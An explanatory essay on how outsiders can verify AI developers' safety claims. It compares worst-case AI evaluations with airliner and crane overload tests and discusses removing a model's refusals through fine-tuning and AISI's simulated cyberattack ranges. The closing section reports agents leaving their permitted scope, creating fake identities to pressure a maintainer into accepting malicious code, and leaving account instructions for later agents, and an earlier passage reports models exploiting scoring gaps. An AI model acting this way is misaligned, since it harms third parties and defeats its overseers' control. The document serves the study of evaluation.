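# Independent verification of AI safety claims under worst-case deployment conditions

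## What is being verified, by whom, and under which conditions?

Independent verification of AI safety claims means that people outside an AI company check what the company says about the safety of its systems. Older industries have long done this. Engineers load a wing or a crane beyond anything it should meet in service, and an outsider can see that it holds. AI companies now claim, for instance, that a model will not help a novice make a weapon, or that it will keep to the task its user set. It is much less clear how far an outsider can confirm such claims, especially in the worst case, meaning the most demanding conditions that the claim covers.

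A model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, usually text, into an output. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a budget of time or computation. An agent is a model whose harness lets it act over many steps. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, using misleading instructions, role-play or persistence. A system card is the report, including test results, that a developer publishes with a new model.

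Demand for outside checks of AI systems rose sharply in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face that summer, and executives of six companies later signed a White House document promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. In November, OpenAI named four outside groups that will examine its systems from within, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The checks also became harder to carry out. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais et al., 2026) cites that year's International AI Safety Report, which found that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Outside testers also have less time, sometimes days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people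 testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

### The parts of a safety claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of statement that are easily confused. Descriptive statements report a measurement, such as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), while normative statements give a verdict, such as that a model is below a threshold of concern, adequately mitigated, or safe enough to release. Release decisions rest on the verdicts, which, according to them, have the least published evidence behind them. Published red-team summaries, for example, are typically a few paragraphs long and omit the protocol and the reasoning behind the threshold.

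Nobody can test the claim "the model will not help with a cyberattack" as it stands. An assessor would need to know which system it covers, what property that system maintains, to what level, and under what conditions.

It can be unclear which system is being verified. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which warns that one "model" may exist in many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. These differences can matter a good deal. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, set Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished it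 in 3 of 10 attempts. In May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint under the same name had finished it in 6 of 10, and had also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck alone could produce the gap between three and six, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, anyone relying on the April result in May would have been relying on a test of a different checkpoint.

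The harness is also part of the system. AISI varied how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each model could use on the first simulation. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the number of steps the newest models completed was still rising steeply past a million tokens, while an older model, GPT-4o, levelled off early. A finding that a model cannot complete the attack may therefore apply only to the token budget tested.

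The property, "help", is even vaguer. It might mean explaining how attackers scan a network, writing working intrusion code, or carrying out the break-in. A model could refuse every request to carry out a break-in but still explain network scanning whenever asked. Whether that refutes the claim depends on the definition of "help", which somebody has to write down before the test.

Read literally, "will not" means never, which no finite number of tests can show. A checkable claim therefore states a harm rate, the share of trials in which a system does the harmful thing. Even a low rate can cause many harms at scale. At one harmful answer per thousand requests, a million requests would produce about a thousand harmful answers. The claim should also state how the rate was measured. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) points out that the rate depends on the procedure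 used to draw out the harm, the scoring rule, the assumed kind of attacker and the sampling method, as well as on the model. For example, if the scorer starts to count borderline answers as harmful, the rate goes up even if the model hasn't changed.

The conditions include the users, the tools, the safeguards and the length of use. AISI ran its simulations on small networks without defenders, and the model started with a foothold inside, so success there doesn't show how the model would fare against a bank's security team. A test that sends one question at a time is too gentle, because it misses the user who reframes a request over an hour. Anthropic pointed out this gap in a November 2026 paper, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The EU chapter's definition of "use" includes the developer's own use, so a company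 whose staff run an unreleased model on real work already has a deployment to account for.

A version of the claim that specifies all four parts might read: "This checkpoint, in the company's public chat product with its cyber filters on and no internet access, produces working intrusion code in fewer than one in ten thousand attempts, when the people asking are skilled, have a week each and cannot alter the model." The example is invented, but an outsider could try to disprove such a claim.

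### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The claim that a model "will not help" could be true because the model lacks the skill, because it has the skill but does not tend to use it to help, or because something stops it from helping. These are different claims and need different tests.

A capability claim concerns what a system can do when someone tries hard to bring it out, which evaluators call elicitation. They want to find the upper limit of the system's abilities, so they often remove its safeguards first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes evaluations of "helpful-only" versions, which lack trained refusals, and tests that give models tools or make small changes to their internals. One reproducible success shows that a capability exists. Failures are weaker evidence because a poor test harness or a short deadline can cause them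 as easily as a real limit of the model.

Propensity claims describe what a system tends to do of its own accord, which a capability score would not show. Gray Swan, a testing start-up, measured how often models exploit a gap in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

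Propensities also vary with the setting. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents had gone beyond the permitted scope in 10 of its 122 test runs. According to passages quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs). The rate of 10 in 122 applies to that setup, and the rate for the public product, with its classifiers on, would need to be measured separately.

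A safeguard claim concerns the measures that stop a system from doing harm it could otherwise do, such as trained refusals, classifiers and usage monitoring. To test the claim, the tester attacks the system with every safeguard switched on, as it will be for customers. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the AI developers' association Frontier Model Forum, notes that behavioural training often makes only shallow changes and leaves the harmful capability accessible.

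Evidence for one of these claims is usually poor evidence for another. An assessor can learn little from a high refusal rate about what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals. Similarly, a worrying capability result from a version without safeguards does not show that the released product is dangerous. The Forum describes developers as first testing a model's capability against a threshold, then assessing the strength of its safeguards if it crosses that threshold. So as models improve, companies can rely less on the argument that a model is incapable of causing harm and must rely more on the argument that their safeguards prevent it. They must then show that those safeguards work against every attacker the claim covers.

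### Who does the checking

Much of the testing still happens inside the companies, according to Business Standard. Internal teams know their systems well and can fix what they find before release, but they also work for the firm that wants to sell the product. An outside assessor is a person or body that is neither the developer nor the customer. To count as "independent external" under the EU chapter, an assessor must also have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and be free from its control in reaching conclusions.

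The Frontier Model Forum sorts the work of outside assessors into three functions. In confirmation, they examine the developer's existing assessment. In robustness work, they test the same safety claim by different methods. In supplementation, they contribute expertise the developer lacks, as when a biosecurity specialist helps design an internal test. Supplementation may well produce a better test, but it does not independently check the claim. A sentence in a system card about "working with external experts" can refer to any of the three.

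Confirmation covers quite different activities. One is replication, in which an assessor reruns a test with the same prompts and scoring. According to the Forum, this often reveals subtle problems, such as implementation errors, scores that change substantially with small changes in wording, and settings that nobody had thought important. Replication requires a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, both of which are hard to get. It also repeats any flaws in the test's design. If a quiz about pathogens measures general microbiology rather than the ability to build a weapon, a perfect replication will produce the same irrelevant score.

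An audit of documents and practices is meant to catch that kind of mistake. In a methodology review, as the Forum calls it, assessors ask whether a test measures what it claims to measure. In a holistic review, they follow the reasoning from results to the release decision and look for faults such as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Transluce's role in the OpenAI programme, looking for gaps in the company's own alignment evaluations, seems to be this sort of work. Unlike replication, an audit can miss a bug that appears only when somebody runs the test, or a safeguard that fails under load, because reviewers of documents see the intended design.

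Outsiders can also test with new methods, such as AISI's network simulations or a red team's own attacks. The Forum concedes that results depend heavily on the testers' skill, and that the most dangerous attacks may emerge only after release, when many more people are trying. For worst-case claims, these tests are still the most informative outside check, because replication repeats the developer's choice of conditions, which a sceptic would want to vary. However, the Forum's members are the firms under assessment, and its report lets them decide when outsiders are brought in and how deeply they test.

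### From the test to deployment

A test result describes how a system behaved under the test's conditions, no matter who ran the test. Applying that result to deployment is an inference, and Kaur argues that any such inference requires three things.

The test needs enough trials to separate a real difference from noise. Rarer harms require more trials, and for very rare harms the number becomes impractical.

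A test's inputs also have to represent the inputs of real use. Kaur gives the extreme case of a system whose harmful behaviour all lies in a region of inputs that the test almost never draws from but users almost always do. The system passes the test and does harm daily. Ruling this out requires a linking assumption about how test inputs relate to real ones, which someone has to state and defend.

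A model's good behaviour has to extend beyond the tested examples. A model can pass a test by learning to refuse a particular phrasing, but may still comply when the same request is made in the past tense, in another language or inside a role-play.

An evaluation can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, a million prompts of the wrong kind satisfy the first but not the second. Kaur's impression is that current institutions, including AISI, address robustness beyond the tested examples more directly than sample size or representativeness. The EU chapter sets similar requirements under the names internal validity, meaning that a result is accurate in its own setting, and external validity, meaning that it can represent behaviour in other settings. It also requires reproducibility, which Kaur's list leaves out and which matters a great deal to an outsider who wants to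 check the result.

People who evaluate AI systems acknowledge that test results are currently weak evidence of how those systems will behave in other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results tell anyone much outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that sources of variance increase as the scope widens from a model to a system to several interacting agents. "It's a mess," she said. Conrad Stosz of Transluce found it hard to say at any given time whether the evaluations are sufficient, though he still ranked them among the best evidence the industry has.

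Mallen considers the results somewhat informative. He thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems game a task, they are not pursuing some very long-term goal beyond it. This is a claim about the propensities of 2026 systems, and it is much narrower than the claim that they are safe.

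## What does a maximum-load test prove about a machine?

The rules for airliners specify all four parts of a safety claim. The system is an aircraft of a given type, and the property is that its structure holds. The level is one and a half times the largest load expected in service, and the conditions are all the combinations of forces that might break it. To sell an airliner in the United States, a company must demonstrate this claim to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

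### Certifying an airliner's structure

Engineers begin by estimating the limit load, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines as the maximum load expected in service. For a wing, this might be the upward force in a sharp pull-up or a strong gust. They must distribute the forces over the aircraft in a way that closely matches real conditions or errs on the safe side. They must also check their methods against flight measurements, unless they can show that the methods are reliable.

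The ultimate load is the limit load multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5. At limit load, the regulation allows the structure to bend, as long as it recovers without harmful permanent deformation and the bending doesn't interfere with safe operation. At ultimate load, the structure may deform permanently, but it must support the load for at least three seconds without failing. The three-second minimum does not apply to dynamic tests that simulate actual load conditions. The margin between the two loads leaves room for error, since a gust could be stronger than forecast or a batch of metal weaker than the design assumed.

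Engineers must show compliance "for each critical loading condition", because a structure that survives a pull-up might still fail in a hard landing. They can't run every case at ultimate load. *Proof of Structure* (2014), the FAA's guidance on meeting these rules, notes that ultimate-load tests often cause significant permanent deformation, and a deformed airframe is a poor specimen for further tests. So engineers have to choose which cases to run, based on how many specimens they have, how much spare strength the calculations predict, and what smaller tests of individual parts have shown. They may also combine several load cases in one test, with each case critical for a different section of the aircraft.

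The FAA considers compliance by testing alone impractical in most cases and expects much of the evidence to come from analysis. But analysis can replace a test only for kinds of structure where experience has shown it to be reliable. Standard formulas are enough when engineers know exactly how force travels through a structure. For complex modern structures, engineers use finite element models, which divide the structure into many small pieces and compute the forces in each. The FAA considers these models reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them.

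The amount of new testing depends on how far a design departs from earlier ones. A new kind of structure typically needs tests to both limit and ultimate load. A similar structure needs some more tests, and a nearly identical one may need none. For example, if a heavier version of an aircraft has thicker parts and larger fasteners but the same materials and layout, the old tests may still be enough. If the designers change the spacing of the ribs inside the wing, they may need new tests.

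The current rule, *Proof of structure* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires tests to "load levels that are sufficient to verify structural behavior" wherever analysis has no such record. The FAA explained in its proposal for that wording, *Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards-Miscellaneous Structures Requirements*, that a sufficient level may in some cases be less than ultimate load. A certificate therefore sometimes means that somebody tested a closely related design and the calculations matched, not that somebody took that very design to 150%.

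### The 777X test of September 2019

In September 2019, Boeing engineers in Everett, Washington, ran the final static test on an airframe of the new 777X airliner. Weighted pulleys bent the wings up by more than 28 feet, compared with about 9 feet at most in normal flight, according to *Boeing 777X's Fuselage Split Dramatically During September Stress Test*, a Seattle Times report reprinted by AviationPros. At the same time, the rig bent the front and rear of the fuselage down with millions of pounds of force. Boeing also pressurised the cabin to about 10 pounds per square inch, which this test does not usually require.

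The combined forces simulated a manoeuvre at 3.75 g, or 3.75 times the force of gravity. Dividing by the 1.5 factor of safety gives a limit load, the largest load expected in service, of 2.5 g. This is nearly twice the 1.3 g that normal flight reaches at most.

Six FAA observers watched from the control room with Boeing's staff. The structure failed at 1.48 times limit load, which is 99% of ultimate load. The combined bending of the wings and fuselage compressed the keel, the bottom centreline of the fuselage, until its aluminium skin buckled and tore just behind the wheel well. The escaping air split the fuselage partway up its side and blew out a passenger door.

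The regulator saw the failure happen, but Boeing told the public much less, so everyone else had to rely on the company's account and on leaks. Boeing's first statement, as FlightGlobal reported it, described an "issue" at about 99% of the test load that involved a depressurisation of the rear fuselage. Several news outlets wrongly reported that a cargo door had failed, and the extent of the damage became public only when the Seattle Times obtained photographs two months later.

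In 2019, an FAA safety engineer, speaking anonymously, told the Seattle Times that the failure came so close to the target that it barely counted as one. The engineer expected Boeing to compare its measurements with its computer models, reinforce the weak area and prove by analysis that the repair covered the missing 1%. The FAA's spokesman said only that talks were continuing. Under the agency's guidance, the company should investigate the cause of any failure below ultimate load. Whether more testing is needed then depends on how well engineers understand the failure and how far the test validates their analysis.

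Using calculation to show that the repair was good enough can be defended because the failure was local and instruments all over the airframe had recorded the lead-up to it. Engineers could correct the model and check whether it now reproduced the failure at the right place and load. This might still look too lenient, since Boeing's engineers had presumably used the same kind of calculation to predict that the keel would hold, and the test showed that they were wrong. The test also stopped at the first thing to break, so it gave no direct evidence about whether some other part would have broken between 1.48 and 1.5.

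The 777-9's certification timeline was still uncertain in November 2026, according to CAPA's *Singapore Airlines confirms 777-9 delivery schedule remains unchanged* (2026). The programme has also had many other problems, including with its engines.

A test to destruction also gives more information than a test that stops at the target. When Boeing tested the original 777 in 1995, it kept pulling until the wings snapped at 1.54 times limit load, so it learned how strong that airframe was. It stopped the 787 test at 1.5 times limit load, which showed only that the wings could carry at least that much. One reason for stopping was that broken composite wings can release unhealthy fibres into the air.

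The observers in the control room could see that the fuselage had split without Boeing's models, but they needed some way to judge whether the pulleys reproduced the right forces and whether the airframe on the rig matched the design. The FAA's guidance lists both among the things to review when interpreting a test, along with the fixtures and the instruments. To connect the test to a real flight, an outsider has to rely on documents and calculations, most of which the manufacturer produces.

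### One specimen or every unit

The test damaged the 777X airframe beyond repair, which was acceptable because the airframe was never going to carry passengers. Engineers call this a type test, in which one unit represents the design. In a proof test, they instead overload each unit that will enter service, as is common for cranes and pressure vessels.

A proof test must use a smaller overload than a test meant to find the breaking point, because the machine must still be fit for use afterwards. The European Union's Machinery Directive generally sets the static test load at 1.25 times the maximum working load for powered lifting machinery, and at 1.5 times for hand-operated machinery and accessories such as slings. A further test, in which the machine moves the load, uses a factor of 1.1. US workplace rules for overhead cranes set similar limits. They recommend a rating no higher than 80%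 of the load that the crane held in its test, and they normally forbid test loads above 125% of the rating.

The widely used American code for pressure vessels, from the engineering society ASME, sets a water-pressure test at 1.3 times the maximum allowable working pressure, corrected for temperature. The EU's Pressure Equipment Directive generally requires at least 1.43 times the maximum allowable pressure. Inspectors prefer water to gas because it stores little energy under pressure, so a vessel that bursts does much less damage. If they have to test with gas, the American factor drops to 1.1.

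A type test leaves a buyer unsure whether the aircraft delivered is as strong as the one tested. A crane's proof test avoids this doubt because the inspector loads the same crane the buyer receives, but it demonstrates a smaller margin and may have weakened the crane.

### What surviving a proof load does to the odds

To see how much a proof test can achieve, suppose a factory makes cranes whose strengths, as a percentage of the rated load, follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 15. The largest load placed on a crane in its working life, measured on the same scale, follows another normal distribution, with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 12. Strength and largest load are independent, and a crane fails if its largest load exceeds its strength.

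For an untested crane, the margin (strength minus load) is also normal. Its mean is 150 − 90 = 60, and its standard deviation is √(15² + 12²), or about 19.2. The crane fails if the margin is below zero, which is 3.12 standard deviations below the mean, so the chance of failure is about 9 in 10,000.

Now the inspectors load every crane to 125. Cranes weaker than that break in the yard, and they make up about 4.8% of the total. The surviving cranes follow the original curve with its weak tail cut off and the remainder scaled up so that the probabilities still add to one. Let f(r) be the height of the original strength curve at strength r, and let F(q) be the share of cranes weaker than the proof load q. The curve for the survivors is then:

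f(r) / (1 − F(q)) for r above q, and zero for r below q.

To find the new chance of failure, take each strength above q, multiply the height of the new curve by the chance that the service load exceeds that strength, and add up the results:

P(failure) = 1 / (1 − F(q)) × ∫ f(r) × P(load > r) dr, with r running from q to infinity.

For q = 125, the integral comes to about 5.8 in 100,000. Dividing by 0.952, the share of cranes that survived, gives about 6 in 100,000. The proof test has made failure roughly fifteen times less likely.

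The size of that improvement depends on the exact shape of the two curves, whose far tails are hard to measure. But whatever the shape of the strength curve, every survivor was stronger than 125 when the inspectors tested it, so it can fail only if a service load exceeds 125. On the assumed load curve, that happens to about 18 cranes in 10,000. This upper limit on failures is higher than the estimated 9 in 10,000 for untested cranes, but it would hold even if the manufacturer's strength figures were completely wrong. If a cut-out reliably prevented any load above 125, the chance of failure would be zero.

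Overload tests are useful to outsiders because they let an inspector check a crane's strength without trusting the manufacturer's account of it. The inspector still has to know what loads the crane will meet and accept some assumptions about how the test relates to use.

### The four premises of an overload test

The argument from "it held in the test" to "it will hold in service" relies on four premises:

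- Bounded load: the largest load in service stays within the load that the test covered.
- Monotonicity: a structure that survives a larger load also survives every smaller one.
- Constancy: the structure is as strong in use as it was in the test.
- Representativeness: the tested unit stands for the units in service.

All four are good approximations for many machines, and each of them sometimes fails.

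A limit load is a forecast of the greatest load that pilots and weather will put on an aircraft, and it can be wrong. In 2001 an Airbus A300 lost its tail fin shortly after leaving New York. The fin was as strong as the rules required, but the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the loss to a pilot's rudder inputs, which had created loads beyond the ultimate design load.

The crane example shows how sensitive the result is to the assumed loads. Suppose customers work their cranes harder than the manufacturer assumed, so that the mean of the largest load is 105 instead of 90. Every crane has still passed the same proof test at 125, but its chance of failure is now more than 26 in 10,000. That is over forty times the earlier figure and higher than the chance for an untested crane under the original loads. This is a good reason to fit a limiter, because the machine then restricts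 the load and the manufacturer doesn't have to rely on an assumption about its users.

A physical overload test can't jump straight to 150% load, so it passes through every lower level on the way up. When the 777X keel broke at 148%, the airframe had just held every lower level of the same pattern of forces. Engineers had watched it survive those loads at least once, so they didn't have to infer that it could.

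When the pattern of the load changes, "smaller" no longer has a clear meaning. A steel tank can pass a test at an internal pressure of 13 atmospheres and then collapse under a net external pressure of less than one atmosphere, if steam inside it condenses and leaves a partial vacuum. The second load is much smaller, but it pushes the walls inward, and thin walls that are strong in tension can buckle easily. Similarly, a modest force repeated at a structure's natural frequency can build up vibrations that a large steady force would not cause.

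Combined loads cause a similar problem. The keel of the 777X buckled because wing bending and fuselage bending both compressed it. If engineers had bent the wings in one test and the fuselage in another, the plane might have passed both. For this reason, the rules refer to critical loading conditions instead of a single maximum load. Somebody has to identify the right combinations, because the test can't reveal a critical condition that nobody included.

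A static test doesn't show how long a structure will keep its strength. It applies a load once, for a few seconds, to a structure in good condition. In service, the same structure carries smaller loads many thousands of times, and these can slowly grow cracks until a load well below the original strength breaks it. Engineers test for this process, called fatigue, separately. Boeing's *Bending the 777-9* (2026) describes a second complete airframe on which engineers simulate whole flights, from taxiing to landing, by loading the wings and fuselage and pressurising the cabin. They plan 120,000 cycles, equivalent to more than three lifetimes. The original 777 also had a separate fatigue test, which ran until 1997, although its static test had reached 150% in 1995, according to Boeing's *777 Quality Information*.

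Even after a maximum-load test, some faults show up only in flight. AVweb's *Boeing Solves 777X Thrust Link Issue* reported that cracks in the thrust links, which carry the push of the engines to the airframe, grounded the 777X test aircraft and led Boeing to change the design. The grounding came years after the static test.

Corrosion also reduces strength over time, and heat reduces it immediately. Inspectors usually test a pressure vessel with cool water even if it will later hold hot gas, so the American code corrects for hot steel being weaker. If the steel can safely carry only 90% as much stress at its working temperature, the code raises the test factor from 1.3 to 1.3 / 0.9, or about 1.44. The correction gives an outsider an explicit linking assumption to check against laboratory measurements of how steel weakens with heat. The US rules for large helicopters, in the electronic Code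 of Federal Regulations (eCFR), similarly require proof of strength to account for the environment in which the structure will operate.

The test can also damage the crane. Suppose the proof load of 125 starts small cracks, so that every crane that survives loses 10 points of strength. The chance of failure then rises from 6 in 100,000 to just under 9 in 10,000, almost exactly what it was without any test, even though inspectors have scrapped nearly one crane in twenty. Corrosion that removed 10 points of strength after the test would have the same effect. This is why inspectors check a unit for deformation and cracks after a proof test, and again during its service life.

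**Representativeness.** The specimen in a type test may be stronger than the units built after it. If engineers rely on tests alone for a flight structure with a single load path, where no other element can take the load when one breaks, they have to raise the test loads to allow for variation in the material. For metals, the FAA accepts a factor of 1.15 in place of a detailed analysis, which raises the ultimate test load from 1.5 to 1.725 times limit load. Structures with several load paths need no such correction, because one weak part is less likely to cause the whole structure to fail.

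Materials vary, and the manufacturer may also build something different from what it tested. Boeing has more than 30 finished 777-9s in storage, some dating from 2020, and AIN's *777X Changes Force Boeing to Learn Lessons From Past Mistakes* (2026) explains that Boeing must bring each one to the certified configuration before delivery. Boeing began building them long before the tests ended, and the tests led to design changes. Hardly any two of these early aircraft match, so engineers must define the work for each one separately.

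Boeing at least intends to keep track of the differences, but on the 787 it failed to. Suppliers in several countries built large sections under their own procedures and kept their own records, and Boeing's engineers later had to inspect individual aircraft to find out how they had been built. The FAA eventually took over issuing airworthiness certificates for all 787s. No strength test could have solved this problem, because even a perfect result is of little use to a buyer if nobody can establish how their aircraft differs from the tested one.

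### Why software breaks monotonicity

Conventional software, meaning programs that people write line by line, satisfies some of these premises better than any machine. Copies of a program are identical, so a test of one copy on a given computer setup is a test of all of them. Neither repeated use nor testing weakens the program. But monotonicity, on which the idea of a maximum load depends, mostly doesn't hold for software.

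A program that calculates how widely a set of measurements varies might use the usual formula for sample variance, which divides by the number of measurements minus one. A demanding tester might give the program a million measurements, and it could handle them without difficulty. If a customer then enters a single measurement, the program tries to divide by zero and crashes. The test with the largest input would not have revealed this failure with the smallest, and neither would a test with two measurements.

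In a steel beam, stress and bending increase gradually with load over most of the range, so a measurement at one load is informative about nearby loads, and instruments can often detect signs of failure in advance. A program contains instructions of the form "if this is true, do A, otherwise do B", and changing one character of the input can switch it from A to B, even though the two branches may have nothing in common. No quantity like stress rises steadily as the program approaches a faulty branch. A programmer could also have hidden a back door that opens only for one particular password, and the program would behave normally for every other password, however long or strange.

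Overload tests do work for some properties of software. If a website copes with 10,000 visitors a second, it will probably cope with 5,000 making the same kinds of request, because memory and processing time behave somewhat like physical capacity. Engineers routinely run such load tests, which are informative about whether a system keeps running under heavy load, but much less so about whether it gives the right answer to an unusual request.

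Without monotonicity, passing the most extreme test doesn't show that a system would pass milder ones, and testing every case is rarely possible. A program that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 585 years. Testers can instead examine the program's logic or try a sample of inputs. The strength of a conclusion from a sample depends on how many inputs they try and how they choose them.

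## What would a maximum-load test of an AI system be?

No single prompt is the heaviest load for an AI model, so assessors can't copy the wing test directly. Instead, they make everything around the model as favourable to harm as the claim allows. They switch off its safeguards, give it good tools and a large budget, and have skilled people run it. If anyone can download the model, assessors may also train it further in the dangerous skill.

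### How assessors build the worst case

Safeguards can make a capable model look as if it knows nothing useful. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the trained network and alter it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested it on questions about creating biological threats. The released version refused to answer and scored about zero. After further training to remove the refusals and improve its skills, the model beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

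A good harness matters because an agent with a terminal can run its own code, read the error message and try again. Each retry uses tokens, so the token budget matters too. AISI and the security company Irregular found in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. Evaluators also need the skill to choose tools and notice when a model has failed for a trivial reason. The international measurement network NAAIMES (2026) wrote its best-practice document partly to give outside evaluators more specific guidance on elicitation.

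A worst-case test of an open-weight model should include further training, because the developer can't watch what people do with the model or take it back. In October 2026, AISI reported that leaving dangerous material out of the original training data was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that it would not necessarily survive fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of examples.

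### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI wanted to know what a well-funded attacker could turn it into. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. This assumption, which could be wrong, corresponds to the limit load in the wing test because it describes the most that the model should have to withstand.

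The researchers then acted as attackers. They trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outputs the trainer wants, until it almost never refused unsafe requests. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and solve specialist problems. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a small system to find hidden text.

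OpenAI's researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a model the company had placed below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one of four biology benchmarks and worse on the other three. It fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

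The cyber training achieved less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and on five small simulated networks every model scored zero unless it received hints. None of the other methods the researchers tried, such as training on successful solutions and letting the model choose among several possible next steps, added more than four percentage points. They estimated by extrapolation that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching published code for flaws, but probably not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

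These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They are good evidence that one capable team, with better training methods than most attackers have, couldn't make gpt-oss much more capable at the time, but weaker evidence about the limits of what the model can do. Many of the cyber failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too soon, which a better harness might partly fix. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their harness was simple and that other researchers had improved results with more elaborate ones.

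Outside reviewers covered only part of the study. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further biology tests with OpenAI. On average the altered model performed about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1, an existing open-weight model, with web browsing. SecureBio, the evaluation non-profit METR and the researcher Daniel Kang also gave feedback. But OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself, with its own software, and published only an outline of the method to avoid helping attackers. Other groups therefore can't rerun OpenAI's attempt, though they can download gpt-oss and try to do better.

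### AISI's simulated networks

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its 32-step corporate network attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit.

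In May, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* These results depend heavily on the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million, it would have recorded no completions.

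AISI's other network, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower a month later.

Besides having no defenders, both networks let the model set off alarms without penalty. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December 2026, AISI announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its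 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

It is hard to say how severe this test was, because it was harsher than real use in some respects and milder in others. The models had no safeguards and faced no human security team, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the agents more initial access than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. These conditions made success more likely than it would be against a well-run company. But the agents worked alone, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's view that human steering, a better harness or a bigger budget could each improve the results. Engineers can say that they loaded the 777X to 148% of its limit load, but there is no equivalent percentage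 for Zero Energy.

### When the worst case includes the open internet

In July 2026, AISI carried out 122 runs with seven models as part of a comparison between an existing network and a new one. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents went out of scope and took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

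In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. A human reviewer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

The report lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. By subtraction, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of its 35. The runs influenced one another, so these figures are not ordinary failure rates, which treat each run as a separate trial. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

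AISI's setup also contributed, because some prompts wrongly gave the agents the impression that they couldn't solve the task within its intended scope. However, agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. So the runs show that these models can act this way under pressure, though they give little idea of how often the models would do so elsewhere.

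AISI responded by tightening its control of internet access and introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a run. It also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra for the same kind of behaviour in a simulation, again with the cyber classifiers off, and published the results on 28 September. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

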